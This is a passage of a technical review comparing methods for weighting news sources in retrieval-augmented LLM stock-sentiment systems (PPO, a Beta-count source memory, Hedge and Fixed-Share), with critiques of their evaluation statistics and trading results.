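The reinforcement learning version of Zhao and Welsch's 2024 system trains its policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The policy's input state includes the weights, accuracy and returns mentioned earlier, as well as the average keyword overlap and technical indicators such as MACD and RSI, which summarise price trends. A policy network turns the state into eight numbers, which the program rescales to sum to 1 and uses as the new source weights.

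Retrieval, labeling and the reward of +1 or −1 then work as before. A second network, the value network, estimates the reward from that state. The program subtracts this estimate from the actual reward to get the advantage, then makes the chosen weights more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The limit on the size of an update comes from the clipped objective that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced:

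objective = average of min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here A is the advantage, and the ratio is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Zhao and Welsch set ε to 0.2. If an action had an advantage of +1 and the new policy makes it 1.5 times as likely, it contributes only 1.2, so raising its probability beyond 1.2 times the old value gains nothing. If the action had an advantage of −1 and has become 1.5 times as likely, it contributes the full −1.5, so the program can still correct the mistake by lowering the action's probability.

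Schulman and colleagues tested their method on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The method averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit. This is good evidence for clipping in robotics, but the best ε for source weights could be different. Clipping also limits only the distance from the previous policy, so many small updates in the same direction can still change the weights a lot.

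The last layer of Zhao and Welsch's network is linear, so it can output negative numbers, and dividing by the sum doesn't remove them. For example, outputs of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 become 0.83, 0.50 and −0.33, which sum to 1 but don't all lie between 0 and 1, as weights must. A softmax layer, which turns any set of numbers into positive shares, would be safer. The policy also has to choose its weights with some randomness, because otherwise the probabilities in the ratio are undefined.

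#### A one-step problem

Reinforcement learning is most useful when an action changes what happens next, as when a robot leans too far forward and is in a worse position a moment later. Source weights don't have this effect. Choosing Bloomberg over Reddit for today's headline doesn't change tomorrow's headline or its return, at least while the system trades too little to move prices.

*One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) explains that a reinforcement learning problem becomes a contextual bandit when actions have no effect on the next state. In a contextual bandit, the program observes a state, picks one action and receives one reward. The weighting problem is not quite a contextual bandit, because its state includes the current weights and past accuracy, which earlier actions affected. But each new action replaces all the weights, so a bad choice does not limit the reward available later.

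This makes one reported setting puzzling. Zhao and Welsch set the discount factor, which controls how much later rewards count, to 1 "for immediate reward evaluation". But a discount factor of 1 normally gives later rewards full weight, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a contextual bandit with a discount factor of 0. If every headline is its own episode, the choice doesn't matter, because there are no later rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that a discount factor of 1 is nearly universal when chatbots are trained on human feedback, where it is harmless for the same reason.

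The setting can do harm when an episode contains many headlines. In an episode of 50 headlines, the total credited to the first action can include 49 rewards that it did not affect. If those rewards are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of about 7, while the action can change its own reward by at most 2. The value network can remove only the predictable part of this noise. Chaithra and colleagues avoid most of the problem by calculating the advantage from one reward at a time. A simpler remedy is to end the episode after each headline.

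Even a single reward is mostly outside the program's control. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that such uncontrolled variation can slow learning, and that separating it out can speed learning up considerably. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) studies problems in which the outside inputs are independent of the action, as headlines and returns are here. Because of this independence, a builder who has stored the headline, documents and return can rerun the same headline with several sets of weights and compare the rewards. If the model gives the same answer each time, the rewards are identical and give no reason to prefer one set of weights over another.

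#### What PPO can still add

Unlike the direct rule, PPO can learn to use different weights in different situations. It also tries varied weights during training, so a source that currently ranks low is still used sometimes. Because it sets all the weights together, it can also find sources that are useful only in combination.

How much of this a system gains depends on what its state includes. Zhao and Welsch's state describes the market in some detail, but its only information about the headline is its keyword overlap with each source. The policy could so learn to favour one outlet in a falling market, but not to favour company filings for earnings news and newspapers for lawsuits.

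At the end, Chaithra and colleagues average the policy's output over all states and use the result as one fixed weight vector, which gives up the advantage of weights that vary with the state. Suppose a policy has learned to give two outlets weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in a rising market and 0.1 and 0.9 in a falling one. If the two markets are equally common, the average is 0.5 and 0.5, the same as before training. A builder who wants a fixed vector has only a few numbers to choose and could search for them directly, without a policy network.

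Simpler methods have also competed with PPO in chatbot training. *Back to Basics* (2024) treats the model's whole answer as a single action and questions whether PPO's extra components are needed. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes several retrieval systems that already use bandits. One of them, M-RAG, learns which partition of a database to search, a problem similar to learning which outlet to trust. The survey warns that hand-written reward proxies in such systems may become unreliable when the type of task or data changes.

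### Source memory

Zhao and Welsch's 2026 system replaces the network with a table of counts. It divides sources into two families, news and company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and uses keywords to sort each headline into one of five event types: earnings, legal matters, transactions, management and operations, or other. With three return windows, the table has 30 cells, each holding a count of successes, a, and a count of failures, b.

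Zhao and Welsch illustrate the update with a headline from April 2020 about Apple's earnings. Suppose the model's three-day prediction is right and cites a passage from an SEC filing. Once the three days have passed, the program adds the class weight to the successes in the cell for filings, earnings and three days. The class weight is larger for rare outcomes. If the model cited both news and filings, each source gets half the weight. A wrong prediction adds to the failures in the same way.

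The program turns the counts into a change in the ranking score as follows:

utility = (a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

shrinkage = (a + b) / (a + b + 30)

adjustment = shrinkage × (utility − 0.5), limited to ±0.20

change in score = 0.30 × adjustment

The utility is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a success rate. Because of the added 1 and 2, a cell with no results starts at 0.5. The shrinkage then keeps the adjustment close to zero for cells with few results.

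With 12 successes and 8 failures, the utility is 13/22 = 0.591 and the shrinkage is 20/50 = 0.4. The adjustment is 0.4 × (0.591 − 0.5) = 0.036, which changes the score by 0.30 × 0.036 = 0.011. The model receives one set of documents for the one-, three- and five-day windows, so the program averages their three adjustments. If the other two cells are still empty, the change falls to 0.004. The largest possible change is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, which requires a utility above 0.70 even in a cell with a long history.

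Adding a bounded amount is much more conservative than multiplying by a weight. A source with a terrible record loses at most 0.06 and can still be selected. A builder can also read the whole table, which isn't possible with a policy network.

Using 0.5 as the neutral point can favor sources with little history. With class weights, a model that always answers "neutral" would have a utility of about 0.34, so an average source may well be below 0.5. Lowering every cell's score by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged, but shrinkage makes the loss smaller for cells with fewer results. Suppose news and filings are both right 45% of the time, with 300 results for news and 20 for filings. News loses 0.014 and filings lose 0.005, so filings rank higher only because the program has tested them less. Replacing 0.5 with the system's average success rate, both as the neutral point and as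 the value to shrink towards, would remove the bias.

Shrinkage also weakens quickly. The test period averaged about 150 news items a day, so a busy cell can reach 30 results within days. These results are not independent, because the 112,640 items fell on only 54,120 combinations of stock and day. On average, about two items shared each return, and many others shared the same market events. A builder could count each combination once or use a shrinkage constant much larger than 30.

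Old results never lose weight in the table, so a source that was useful in the first year still gets credit for it in the third. *RATED* (2026), which selects software tools for AI agents, discounts old feedback so that the ranking can switch when a tool stops working. If source memory multiplied its counts by 0.99 each day, a result would lose half its influence in 69 days. *RATED*'s score adds textual relevance, a learned estimate of reliability and a fixed prior for tools with little history. It also gives little-tested tools a bonus so that the system tries them, whereas source memory does not deliberately try little-tested sources.

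### Which sources get the credit

Credit assignment means deciding which sources to reward or penalize for a prediction. The 2024 loop treats every source in the prompt alike. If one article affected the prediction and four were irrelevant, the outlets behind all five still gain 0.0001 in weight.

Over many headlines, a good source should still stand out because answers are better when it is present, but the difference may be too small to detect. Suppose answers are right 57% of the time when source C is in the prompt and 55% when source D is. After 2,000 uses each, C has gained 0.028 and D 0.020. If the outcomes are independent, chance alone gives the difference a standard deviation of about 0.006, so a real gap of 0.008 is hard to distinguish from chance. Sources A and B above, with accuracies of 60% and 45%, were much easier to tell apart than sources in a real system are likely to be.

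Zhao and Welsch (2026) give credit only to the source families that the model cites. The model must list the passages behind each prediction, and the program ignores any identifier that doesn't match a retrieved passage. About 88% of citations were valid. If no citation is valid, the memory stays unchanged.

Crediting every source family in the prompt, rather than only the cited ones, gave an average F1 score of 0.466 across the three classes. The score was 0.471 with only cited sources credited and 0.438 with no memory, so crediting everything kept about 85% of the improvement. Using citations seems to help a little, but with only two families there was little credit to misplace. It might help more in a system with eight outlets.

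The sources a model cites may differ from the ones that changed its answer. The direct test is to remove one source, run the model again and compare the rewards. If the answer stays the same, the source gets no credit for that headline, even if the answer was right. With eight sources and 20,000 headlines, this could take 160,000 extra model calls. Testing a random sample would take fewer calls and would show whether the citation rule credits the right sources.

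### Hedge and Fixed-Share

None of the three methods above comes with a guarantee about its performance. Older methods from online learning do. Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, imagined a gambler who splits his stake among his friends according to their record at the races. Their algorithm, Hedge, updates each weight by multiplication:

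new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss)

The program then divides the weights by their sum. The loss lies between 0 and 1, so here it could be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The parameter η sets the speed of learning.

The guarantee concerns regret, the difference between the program's total loss and that of the best single source in hindsight. With N sources, T headlines and the best choice of η, the analysis of Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, gives

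regret ≤ √(T × ln N / 2)

For eight sources and 20,000 headlines, the limit is about 144 extra errors, or 0.7 per hundred headlines. The guarantee holds for any sequence of losses, even one an adversary chooses. This is a worst case, so the actual regret may be much lower. But 0.7 percentage points is more than the 0.3 points by which a typical news signal raised the chance of a positive label in the earlier example, so the guarantee may be too loose to show that the program has found a real difference between outlets.

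Hedge concentrates weight on the best source far more than the direct rule does. Suppose that over 2,000 headlines A is right 60% of the time, B 45% and the other six sources 50%. With η at 0.029, the best value for 20,000 headlines, A ends with about 98% of the weight, compared with 16% under the direct rule. Hedge is designed to perform nearly as well as the best source, not to preserve a variety of outlets.

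To apply Hedge to retrieval, a builder would need the loss of every source on every headline, including sources the program didn't use. This means running the model eight times per headline, each time with documents from a different outlet. Hedge's regret bound also assumes that the program's loss is the weighted average of the sources' losses. That is true if the program picks one outlet at random according to the weights and follows its answer, but not if it mixes documents from several outlets in one prompt, because the model's answer to the mixture may differ from all eight separate answers.

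Hedge is also slow to change its mind. If a source trails the leader by 10 percentage points for 10,000 headlines, its weight falls to about three parts in ten trillion of the leader's. It would then need another 10,000 headlines with a 10-point advantage to draw level. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, dealt with this by comparing the program with the best sequence of sources, in which the leader can change. Their method, Fixed-Share, redistributes a small share s of the total weight equally after each Hedge update:

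new weight = (1 − s) × Hedge weight + s / N

When s is 0.001, none of the eight weights can fall below 0.000125, and a source at that minimum would catch up within about 3,100 headlines. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) describes an alternative that sets a minimum weight directly. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that the two approaches have nearly the same guarantee.

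Weights that adapt when the best source changes have a much weaker accuracy guarantee. If the best source changes five times in 20,000 headlines, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' bound allows about 820 extra errors, or 4.1 per hundred headlines.

In *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions*, MohammadpourAzari, Zarei and Fazli (2026) applied Fixed-Share to delayed market rewards. Their program chooses between following a stock prediction, doing the opposite and holding a safe portfolio that doesn't depend on the prediction. It can calculate what each choice would have earned, so it has the complete feedback Hedge needs. They didn't know how often the best choice would change, so they ran Fixed-Share with several values of s and combined the runs with Hedge.

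Their rewards arrive after five trading days, so each decision uses slightly old weights. They proved that the loss from this delay is at most the total amount by which the weights moved while the rewards were pending. The loss is therefore small when the weights change slowly, which is relevant to any system that learns from three-day or five-day returns.

MohammadpourAzari and colleagues describe their result as a guarantee about learning, not about beating the market. If following and reversing the prediction both do badly, the program can do no better than the safe portfolio. On 82 stocks held back for testing, neither following nor reversing the prediction beat investing equally in every stock.

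Regret has the same limitation when the reward is wrong, because it compares the program with the source that scores best on that reward. Suppose one outlet reports accurately, and answers drawn from its context match the next day's return 45% of the time. Another outlet repeats the previous day's price move, and in a trending market its answers match 52% of the time. Hedge will move nearly all the weight to the second outlet while its regret bound still holds, and the direct rule would make the same mistake more slowly.

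## What the source-weighting studies found

Three published studies have tuned source weights on stock returns. In 2024, Zhao and Welsch tested their system on texts that people had labeled for sentiment. Chaithra and colleagues tested their Indian version on labels derived from returns. *Learning Whom to Trust* (2026), the current version of Zhao and Welsch's paper on source memory, tested predictions of residual returns and repeated the experiment with random feedback.

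| | Data for tuning | Test data | Change from static weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Welsch, 2024 | 20,000 headlines, 2018–2020 | 7,234 texts with human labels | Accuracy up 2.2 to 3.1 points |
| Chaithra and colleagues | The test headlines | 6,134 headlines, 2024–2025 | Accuracy down 1.0 to up 0.6 points |
| Zhao and Welsch, 2026 | Earlier test items with known returns | 112,640 news items, 2021–2023 | Macro-F1 up 3.3 points |

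Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three classes, with each class counting equally.

### Agreement with human readers

In 2024, Zhao and Welsch tuned the weights on headlines for randomly chosen stocks and dates, then scored the system on two sentiment benchmarks, Twitter Financial News Sentiment and Financial PhraseBank. These scores are not based on stock returns. The creator of the Twitter benchmark wrote on Hugging Face that he had annotated it himself, so accuracy on that benchmark measures agreement with one person's labels.

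The table shows the results for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Every figure except the original model's is the average of ten training runs with different random seeds.

| Version | Twitter accuracy | Twitter F1 | PhraseBank accuracy | PhraseBank F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.605 | 0.408 | 0.652 | 0.425 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.834 | 0.765 | 0.738 | 0.718 |
| With retrieval, equal weights | 0.883 | 0.819 | 0.781 | 0.741 |
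| With the direct rule | 0.905 | 0.870 | 0.812 | 0.782 |
| With PPO | 0.910 | 0.878 | 0.810 | 0.781 |

Fine-tuning on labeled texts accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy on the Twitter benchmark. Retrieval then added 4.9 points, and tuning the source weights added another 2.2 points with the direct rule or 2.7 with PPO.

These figures have two kinds of random error. One comes from the training runs, whose accuracies had standard deviations of 0.016 to 0.024 once retrieval was in place. The other comes from the limited number of test texts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent items as

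standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The dataset card on DagsHub lists 2,486 texts in the part of the Twitter benchmark that Zhao and Welsch used, which gives a standard error of about 0.006. Combining the two kinds of error gives a standard error of roughly 0.012 for the difference between tuned and equal weights, so the gains on both benchmarks are about two to two and a half standard errors. This calculation probably overstates the error, because both versions ran on the same texts. Miller recommends comparing two systems item by item, which removes the variation caused by some texts being harder than others.

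The improvement over equal weights is probably real. PPO scored 0.5 points higher than the other tuning method on one benchmark and 0.2 points lower on the second, so the difference between the two methods is probably noise.

Whether the stock returns caused the improvement is less clear. Equal weights give Reddit and Twitter a quarter of the total, and a person with no market data might well have given them less. A fairer test would include weights set by hand and weights tuned on returns shuffled between headlines. Zhao and Welsch report neither, so we can't tell whether the returns supplied useful information or whether any move away from social media would have done as well.

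The benchmarks also suit this system poorly. Many of their texts lack a stock symbol or a date, which the search needs to find relevant articles. Without a date, the search may also return articles written after the text.

The abstract of the 2024 paper describes a gain of 1% to 6% over existing models. The best earlier result in the comparison, from Fatemi and Hu (2023), was an accuracy of 0.903 on Twitter and 0.807 on PhraseBank. PPO's scores of 0.910 and 0.810 are too close to these to establish an advantage. PPO's lead over GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 0.835 on Twitter, is much larger, but fine-tuning alone had already brought Llama 2 to 0.834. The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo therefore mostly shows the value of training on similar labels, not of weighting sources.

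### A constant answer on the Indian test

Chaithra and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, on Indian headlines with sentiment labels. The model retrieved context from 8,000 headlines about companies in the NIFTY 50 index. They tested each version that used retrieval with and without "price context", a text description of the stock's prices over the previous three trading days. The last row of the table is calculated from their class counts.

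| Version | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Accuracy with price context | Weighted F1 with price context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no retrieval | 0.5520 | 0.5375 | n/a | n/a |
| Static weights, cosine similarity | 0.6094 | 0.5722 | 0.6619 | 0.5677 |
| Direct rule, cosine similarity | 0.5999 | 0.5705 | 0.6612 | 0.5668 |
| Direct rule, keyword overlap | 0.6153 | 0.5746 | 0.6650 | 0.5674 |
| PPO | 0.6109 | 0.5733 | 0.6630 | 0.5683 |
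| Always "neutral" (calculated) | 0.6722 | 0.5404 | 0.6722 | 0.5404 |

Without price context, retrieval raised accuracy by 5.7 points, but tuning the weights hardly changed accuracy. With cosine similarity, the direct rule produced about 58 fewer correct answers than static weights. The keyword version produced about 36 more, but it changed both the similarity measure and the weights. Chaithra and colleagues did not report a keyword result without feedback, so we can't tell which change helped. PPO produced about nine more correct answers out of 6,134.

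Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.006 by Miller's formula. If exactly one of two versions is correct on a share d of the n headlines, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is roughly √(d / n). If d is 10%, that standard error is 0.004, which makes the loss with cosine similarity 2.4 standard errors, the keyword version's gain 1.5 and PPO's gain 0.4. The best-supported effect of the feedback in this study would then be a small loss.

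Even these standard errors are probably too small, because headlines about the same company on the same day share one label. Miller describes the same problem in reading tests that ask many questions about each passage. On one test, accounting for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. To apply his correction here, a builder would group the headlines by company and day, or by day alone if market-wide moves drive many of the labels.

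#### The majority-class baseline

A majority-class baseline is the accuracy from always predicting the most common label. The test set has 823 positive, 1,188 negative and 4,123 neutral headlines, so always answering "neutral" scores 67.2%, higher than every other accuracy in the table. The best version scored 66.5%, or 44 fewer correct answers.

With price context, the accuracy of all four retrieval versions rose to about 0.66, but their weighted F1 scores fell slightly. Chaithra and colleagues explain that the model gained accuracy mostly by answering "neutral" more often, and that the price data did not help it find the rarer classes.

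The system does better on weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the three classes in proportion to their size. Always answering "neutral" has a precision of 0.672 and a recall of 1 for the neutral class, which gives an F1 of 0.804. Its F1 for the other two classes is zero, so its weighted F1 is 0.672 × 0.804 = 0.540. The retrieval versions score about 0.57, so they find some of the positive and negative cases. However, the neutral class still has two thirds of the weight in this average, and the scores for static and tuned source weights differ by at most 0.0024. Macro-F1 would be more informative, because always answering "neutral" would score only 0.27.

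The reward in this study depends on accuracy, not F1. A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one earns −1, so the average reward is 2 × accuracy − 1. PPO's final accuracy gives an average reward of 0.22, while always answering "neutral" would earn 0.34. PPO can't make the model answer "neutral" directly, but it can gain reward by choosing sources that make the model do so more often.

#### Tuning on the test set

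The PPO algorithm printed in Chaithra and colleagues' paper lists the test set as an input and takes its reward from the test labels. They then apply the resulting weights to the full test set. The 0.6109 figure therefore measures how well PPO fitted these headlines, not how well its weights would work on new ones.

The direct rule also runs over the whole evaluation set. That would be acceptable if the program scored each answer before learning from it and learned only from returns already known at the time. But Chaithra and colleagues describe making predictions with the adjusted weights, which suggests that they tested those weights on the same headlines used to adjust them.

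Tuning on the test set can produce gains of this size. Suppose a program tries ten sets of weights that are all exactly as good as the static ones, but the measured accuracy of each differs from that of the static weights by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will appear about 0.6 points better on average, which matches the largest gain over static weights in the table. To avoid this, a builder could tune the weights on the 2024 headlines and report accuracy only for 2025.

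Chaithra and colleagues conclude that their system significantly improves on both baseline models and static retrieval. Their results support an improvement over the model without retrieval but not over static weights, and some of that improvement may come from more "neutral" answers.

### Random feedback as a control

Zhao and Welsch (2026) used 2020 data to choose the settings of the source memory, then started the test in January 2021 with an empty table. The program adds each result only after its return window has closed, so test outcomes updated the memory but could not change the predictions they were used to score.

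| Version | Macro-F1 | F1 for positive and negative only | Rank correlation with returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.438 | 0.311 | 0.046 |
| Memory with random labels | 0.441 | 0.316 | 0.047 |
| Memory with shuffled event types | 0.456 | 0.336 | 0.054 |
| Source memory | 0.471 | 0.356 | 0.061 |

Unlike the Indian system, this one clearly beats a constant answer on the measure its authors chose. Given the one-day label shares, always answering "neutral" would yield a macro-F1 of only 0.26. Choosing "positive" or "negative" by coin toss, regardless of the news, would score about 0.26 on the two rarer classes. The model scored 0.311 without memory and 0.356 with it, so memory almost doubled the margin over guessing.

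The gain was 2.7 points for one-day returns, 3.5 for three-day returns and 3.7 for five-day returns. Zhao and Welsch suggest that company filings contain guidance and warnings about risks that matter over longer periods. Macro-F1 rose by almost the same amount in the 2020 tuning data, from 0.436 to 0.468, so there is little sign that the settings fit only that year.

#### Why the control is strong evidence

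Source memory changes which documents the model reads, and this could help for reasons unrelated to the market's feedback. For example, reranking might break up groups of near-identical articles. To test for such effects, Zhao and Welsch reran the whole system, replacing every outcome that the memory learned from with a random label. They drew the labels in the proportions seen in 2020 and still scored the predictions against real returns. They repeated the experiment five times.

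Macro-F1 fell to 0.441 (standard deviation 0.003 across the five runs), leaving only about a tenth of the original gain. The memory therefore needed the real returns in order to help. Neither of the other studies shows this.

The class weights make this control even more informative, because with random labels every cell in the table drifts towards a utility of one third, whatever the model predicted and whichever source it cited. Suppose the model predicts "positive" for a one-day return. A random label matches it 18.4% of the time, and each match adds 1.81 to the successes, an average of 0.33 per prediction. The failures grow by an average of 0.67. For "neutral", the successes also grow by an average of 0.33 (0.637 × 0.52).

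Once all the utilities are equal, the memory can only favor sources with fewer results, because shrinkage reduces their penalty. This bias comes from using 0.5 as the neutral point. The control had the same bias and gained almost nothing, so the bias is unlikely to explain the main result.

Work on mathematical reasoning shows why such a control is worth running. *Spurious Rewards* reports that reinforcement learning with correct rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, by 29.1 points on a standard test, while random rewards raised it by 21.4. Without the random-reward run, a researcher would have credited the whole gain to the correct rewards. The paper attributes the gain from random rewards to PPO-style clipping, which can strengthen habits a model already has, and recommends random-reward baselines as a diagnostic.

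That explanation is still disputed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, lists two others. One is that the model had already seen the test problems, since it could complete 54.6% of them when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The other is that strong models gain from such training anyway. The experiments changed the language model's own parameters, so their results don't apply directly to source weights. But two of the three source-weighting studies used PPO with clipping, and neither tried random rewards.

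#### What the control leaves open

Shuffling the event types preserved more than half of the gain. In that test, the program used real returns but filed each result under a random event type. The memory could still learn a general preference between news and filings, but not that filings help with earnings while news helps with lawsuits. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.456, keeping 1.8 points of the original 3.3-point gain. A fixed bonus for one of the two source families, chosen from the 2020 data, might therefore produce much of the same gain, but Zhao and Welsch did not test one.

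The memory may also have changed how often the model answered "neutral". A model that answers "neutral" too often misses many positive and negative cases, so documents that make it answer "neutral" less often could raise its F1 scores without giving it better evidence. The random-label control can't rule this out, because real feedback could lead the memory to give more weight to whichever source family has this effect. Zhao and Welsch don't report the share of each predicted class. A builder should report these shares and compare the two systems again after adjusting their thresholds so that both answer "neutral" equally often.

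It is also unclear how far the result would carry over to other years. The standard deviation of 0.003 measures variation between random shuffles, not between market conditions. The test contains 112,640 news items but only about 753 trading days, and items from the same day reflect much of the same market news. A rough, deliberately conservative calculation treats each day as one observation and assumes that the memory changes whether one prediction in ten is correct. The difference would then have a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a gain of 3.3 points would still be clear. However, the test covers only one three-year period and one group of 89 stocks.

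#### Fine-tuning the reader instead

Zhao and Welsch also used the returns to train the language model, which they call the reader. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They trained it on 31,270 news items from 2019. The results below are averages over five random seeds.

| Reader | Macro-F1 without memory | Macro-F1 with memory |
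|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.438 | 0.471 |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA | 0.452 ± 0.014 | 0.468 ± 0.013 |

Without the memory, fine-tuning added 1.4 points, about one standard deviation across seeds. The memory added 3.3 points to the frozen reader and 1.6 to the fine-tuned one. With the memory active, fine-tuning did not improve results further.

This result supports adjusting retrieval over fine-tuning the reader once. It is weaker evidence that market feedback is generally better used in retrieval, because the fine-tuned reader was trained only on data from 2019, before the pandemic, while the memory kept updating throughout the test. A fairer comparison would retrain the reader regularly on new returns, as Iacovides and colleagues did with FinSMART, or stop updating the memory after 2019.

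### What the trading results can show

Zhao and Welsch simulated portfolios from the predictions in both their studies. The table gives the Sharpe ratios after trading costs. The index is the S&P 500 for the first two rows and QQQ for the last. The standard errors are calculations.

| Period | Equal or static weights | Direct rule | PPO | Source memory | Index | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
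| 2021 | 2.15 | 2.16 | 2.36 | n/a | 2.27 | 1.0 |
| 2022 | −0.81 | −0.52 | −0.56 | n/a | −0.83 | 1.0 |
| 2021–2023 | 0.52 | n/a | n/a | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.6 |

In the 2024 study, Zhao and Welsch reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.36 ± 0.15 for the PPO portfolio in 2021, where 0.15 is the standard deviation across ten random seeds. This reflects the randomness of training and of which headlines the program sampled. Because all ten runs traded in the same market, it doesn't show how much the result depends on the year. If 2021 happened to suit the kinds of stock the system tends to buy, all ten runs benefited.

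Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how precisely one can measure the ratio from a limited history. For T independent daily returns with a daily Sharpe ratio of S, the standard error is approximately

standard error = √((1 + S² / 2) / T)

Because daily Sharpe ratios are small, the standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio is close to 1 divided by the square root of the number of years of data. It is about 1.0 for one year and 0.6 for three. A 95% interval for the PPO portfolio's Sharpe ratio in 2021 therefore runs from roughly 0.4 to 4.3, and the index's ratio was only 0.08 lower than the portfolio's.

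#### Comparing two portfolios

The error in the difference can be smaller than these figures suggest, because two portfolios that rise and fall together share much of their luck. If their daily returns have a correlation of r over Y years, a rough formula is

standard error of the difference = √(2 × (1 − r) / Y)

A lead of 0.08 over one year would be statistically significant only if the correlation between the PPO portfolio and the index were above 0.999. A portfolio that buys some stocks and bets against others is very unlikely to follow the index that closely.

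A builder should use the actual daily returns instead of this formula. *Robust performance hypothesis testing with the Sharpe ratio* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2008) warns that the traditional test is invalid when extreme returns are common or volatile days come in clusters. It recommends repeatedly drawing random blocks of consecutive days, keeping both portfolios' returns for each day together, and recalculating the difference in Sharpe ratios each time. If the resulting interval contains zero, the data don't show that one Sharpe ratio is higher.

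#### Is the index a fair comparison?

The portfolio in the 2024 study bought stocks with positive news scores and shorted those with negative scores, using the proceeds from the short sales to pay for the purchases. The S&P 500 portfolio held no short positions. Investors in the index earn a return for accepting the risk that the whole market falls, while a balanced long-short portfolio should avoid most of that risk. The natural benchmark for the long-short portfolio is therefore a return of zero, and the index is useful mainly for checking how much market risk remains.

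Ledoit and Wolf note that a Sharpe ratio normally uses returns above the risk-free interest rate. If an analyst subtracts an index return instead, the result is, strictly speaking, an information ratio, which measures performance relative to that index. Zhao and Welsch didn't subtract the index's return from their portfolio's returns, so their figures compare two separate investments and don't measure what the news added to the market's return.

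The portfolios appear to have still carried considerable market risk. In 2021, when the index returned 29.1%, even the original Llama model's portfolio returned 28.9%. In 2022, when the index lost 20.0%, that portfolio lost 12.4%, and the others lost money too. This would be expected if the portfolios' long positions responded more strongly to the market than their short positions. Regressing the portfolio's daily returns on the index's would show how much of the profit came from the market.

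According to the abstract, the system also reduced losses fivefold in 2022. The PPO portfolio lost 3.4% on an annualised basis, against 20.2% for the index, but it was only a quarter as volatile. An investor with a quarter of their money in the index and the rest in cash would have had the same volatility and lost about 5.1%, which is 1.7 percentage points more than the PPO portfolio lost.

Negative Sharpe ratios can also rank portfolios misleadingly. The PPO portfolio lost less in 2022 than the direct-rule portfolio and was less volatile, so most investors would have preferred it. Yet its ratio was worse, at −0.56 against −0.52, because dividing a loss by a smaller volatility gives a more negative number.

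Comparing tuned weights with equal weights avoids most of these problems because the trading rule stays the same. In 2021, the direct rule added almost nothing to the Sharpe ratio, while PPO added 0.21. In 2022, both tuned versions lost less than the version with equal weights. These results are encouraging, but two years are too few to establish an improvement of this size.

#### The portfolio built on source memory

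In 2026, Zhao and Welsch used a long-only portfolio. Each day, it divided new money equally among the ten stocks with the best three-day predictions and held them for three days. If fewer than ten stocks had positive predictions, the rest of the money stayed in cash. The annual return rose from 9.9% without memory to 14.2% with it, and volatility fell from 19.1% to 16.9%.

The fairest market benchmark is an equal investment in all 89 stocks, because QQQ holds a different set of stocks in different proportions. The equal investment had a Sharpe ratio of 0.25. Both news portfolios beat both benchmarks, but with standard errors near 0.6, the ranking could easily change in another three years.

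The improvement from memory, 0.32, is also hard to distinguish from chance. By the rough formula above, it would be significant over three years only if the correlation between the two news portfolios were at least 0.96. If the correlation were 0.8, reaching significance would take about 15 years of data. Macro-F1 is much more precise because it uses every prediction, while the portfolio uses only the top ten stocks and gives the most weight to the largest price moves.

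Cash may explain part of the result. A portfolio of so few stocks would normally be more volatile than one holding all 89, but this one was much less volatile. Keeping a constant share in cash would lower the return and the volatility together and leave the Sharpe ratio unchanged, but holding more cash during the fall of 2022 would raise it. A builder could test this by combining randomly selected stocks with as much cash as this portfolio held each day.

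### Which sources gained weight

In the 2024 study, only Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal finished above the starting share of 12.5%, under both tuning methods. Their shares rose by 5 to 10 percentage points, while Reddit's fell to 2% or 3%. PPO produced more uneven shares than the direct rule. Zhao and Welsch attribute the ranking to Reddit's less reliable posts and its broad discussions, which may have little to do with stock prices.

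Their chart describes these figures as weights, but the figures are each source's share of the documents the tuned system retrieved. That share also depends on how many relevant articles the source publishes and how long they are, so even with equal weights, the eight outlets would probably not supply 12.5% each. Measuring the effect of tuning would require comparing the shares with those of the equal-weight system, not with 12.5%.

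Chaithra and colleagues found a larger change. PPO reduced the weights of Business Standard and NDTV Profit, initially the two largest, to zero and left Moneycontrol, Zee Business and The Economic Times with the most influence. The researchers interpret the new weights as a trust profile based on how useful each source was.

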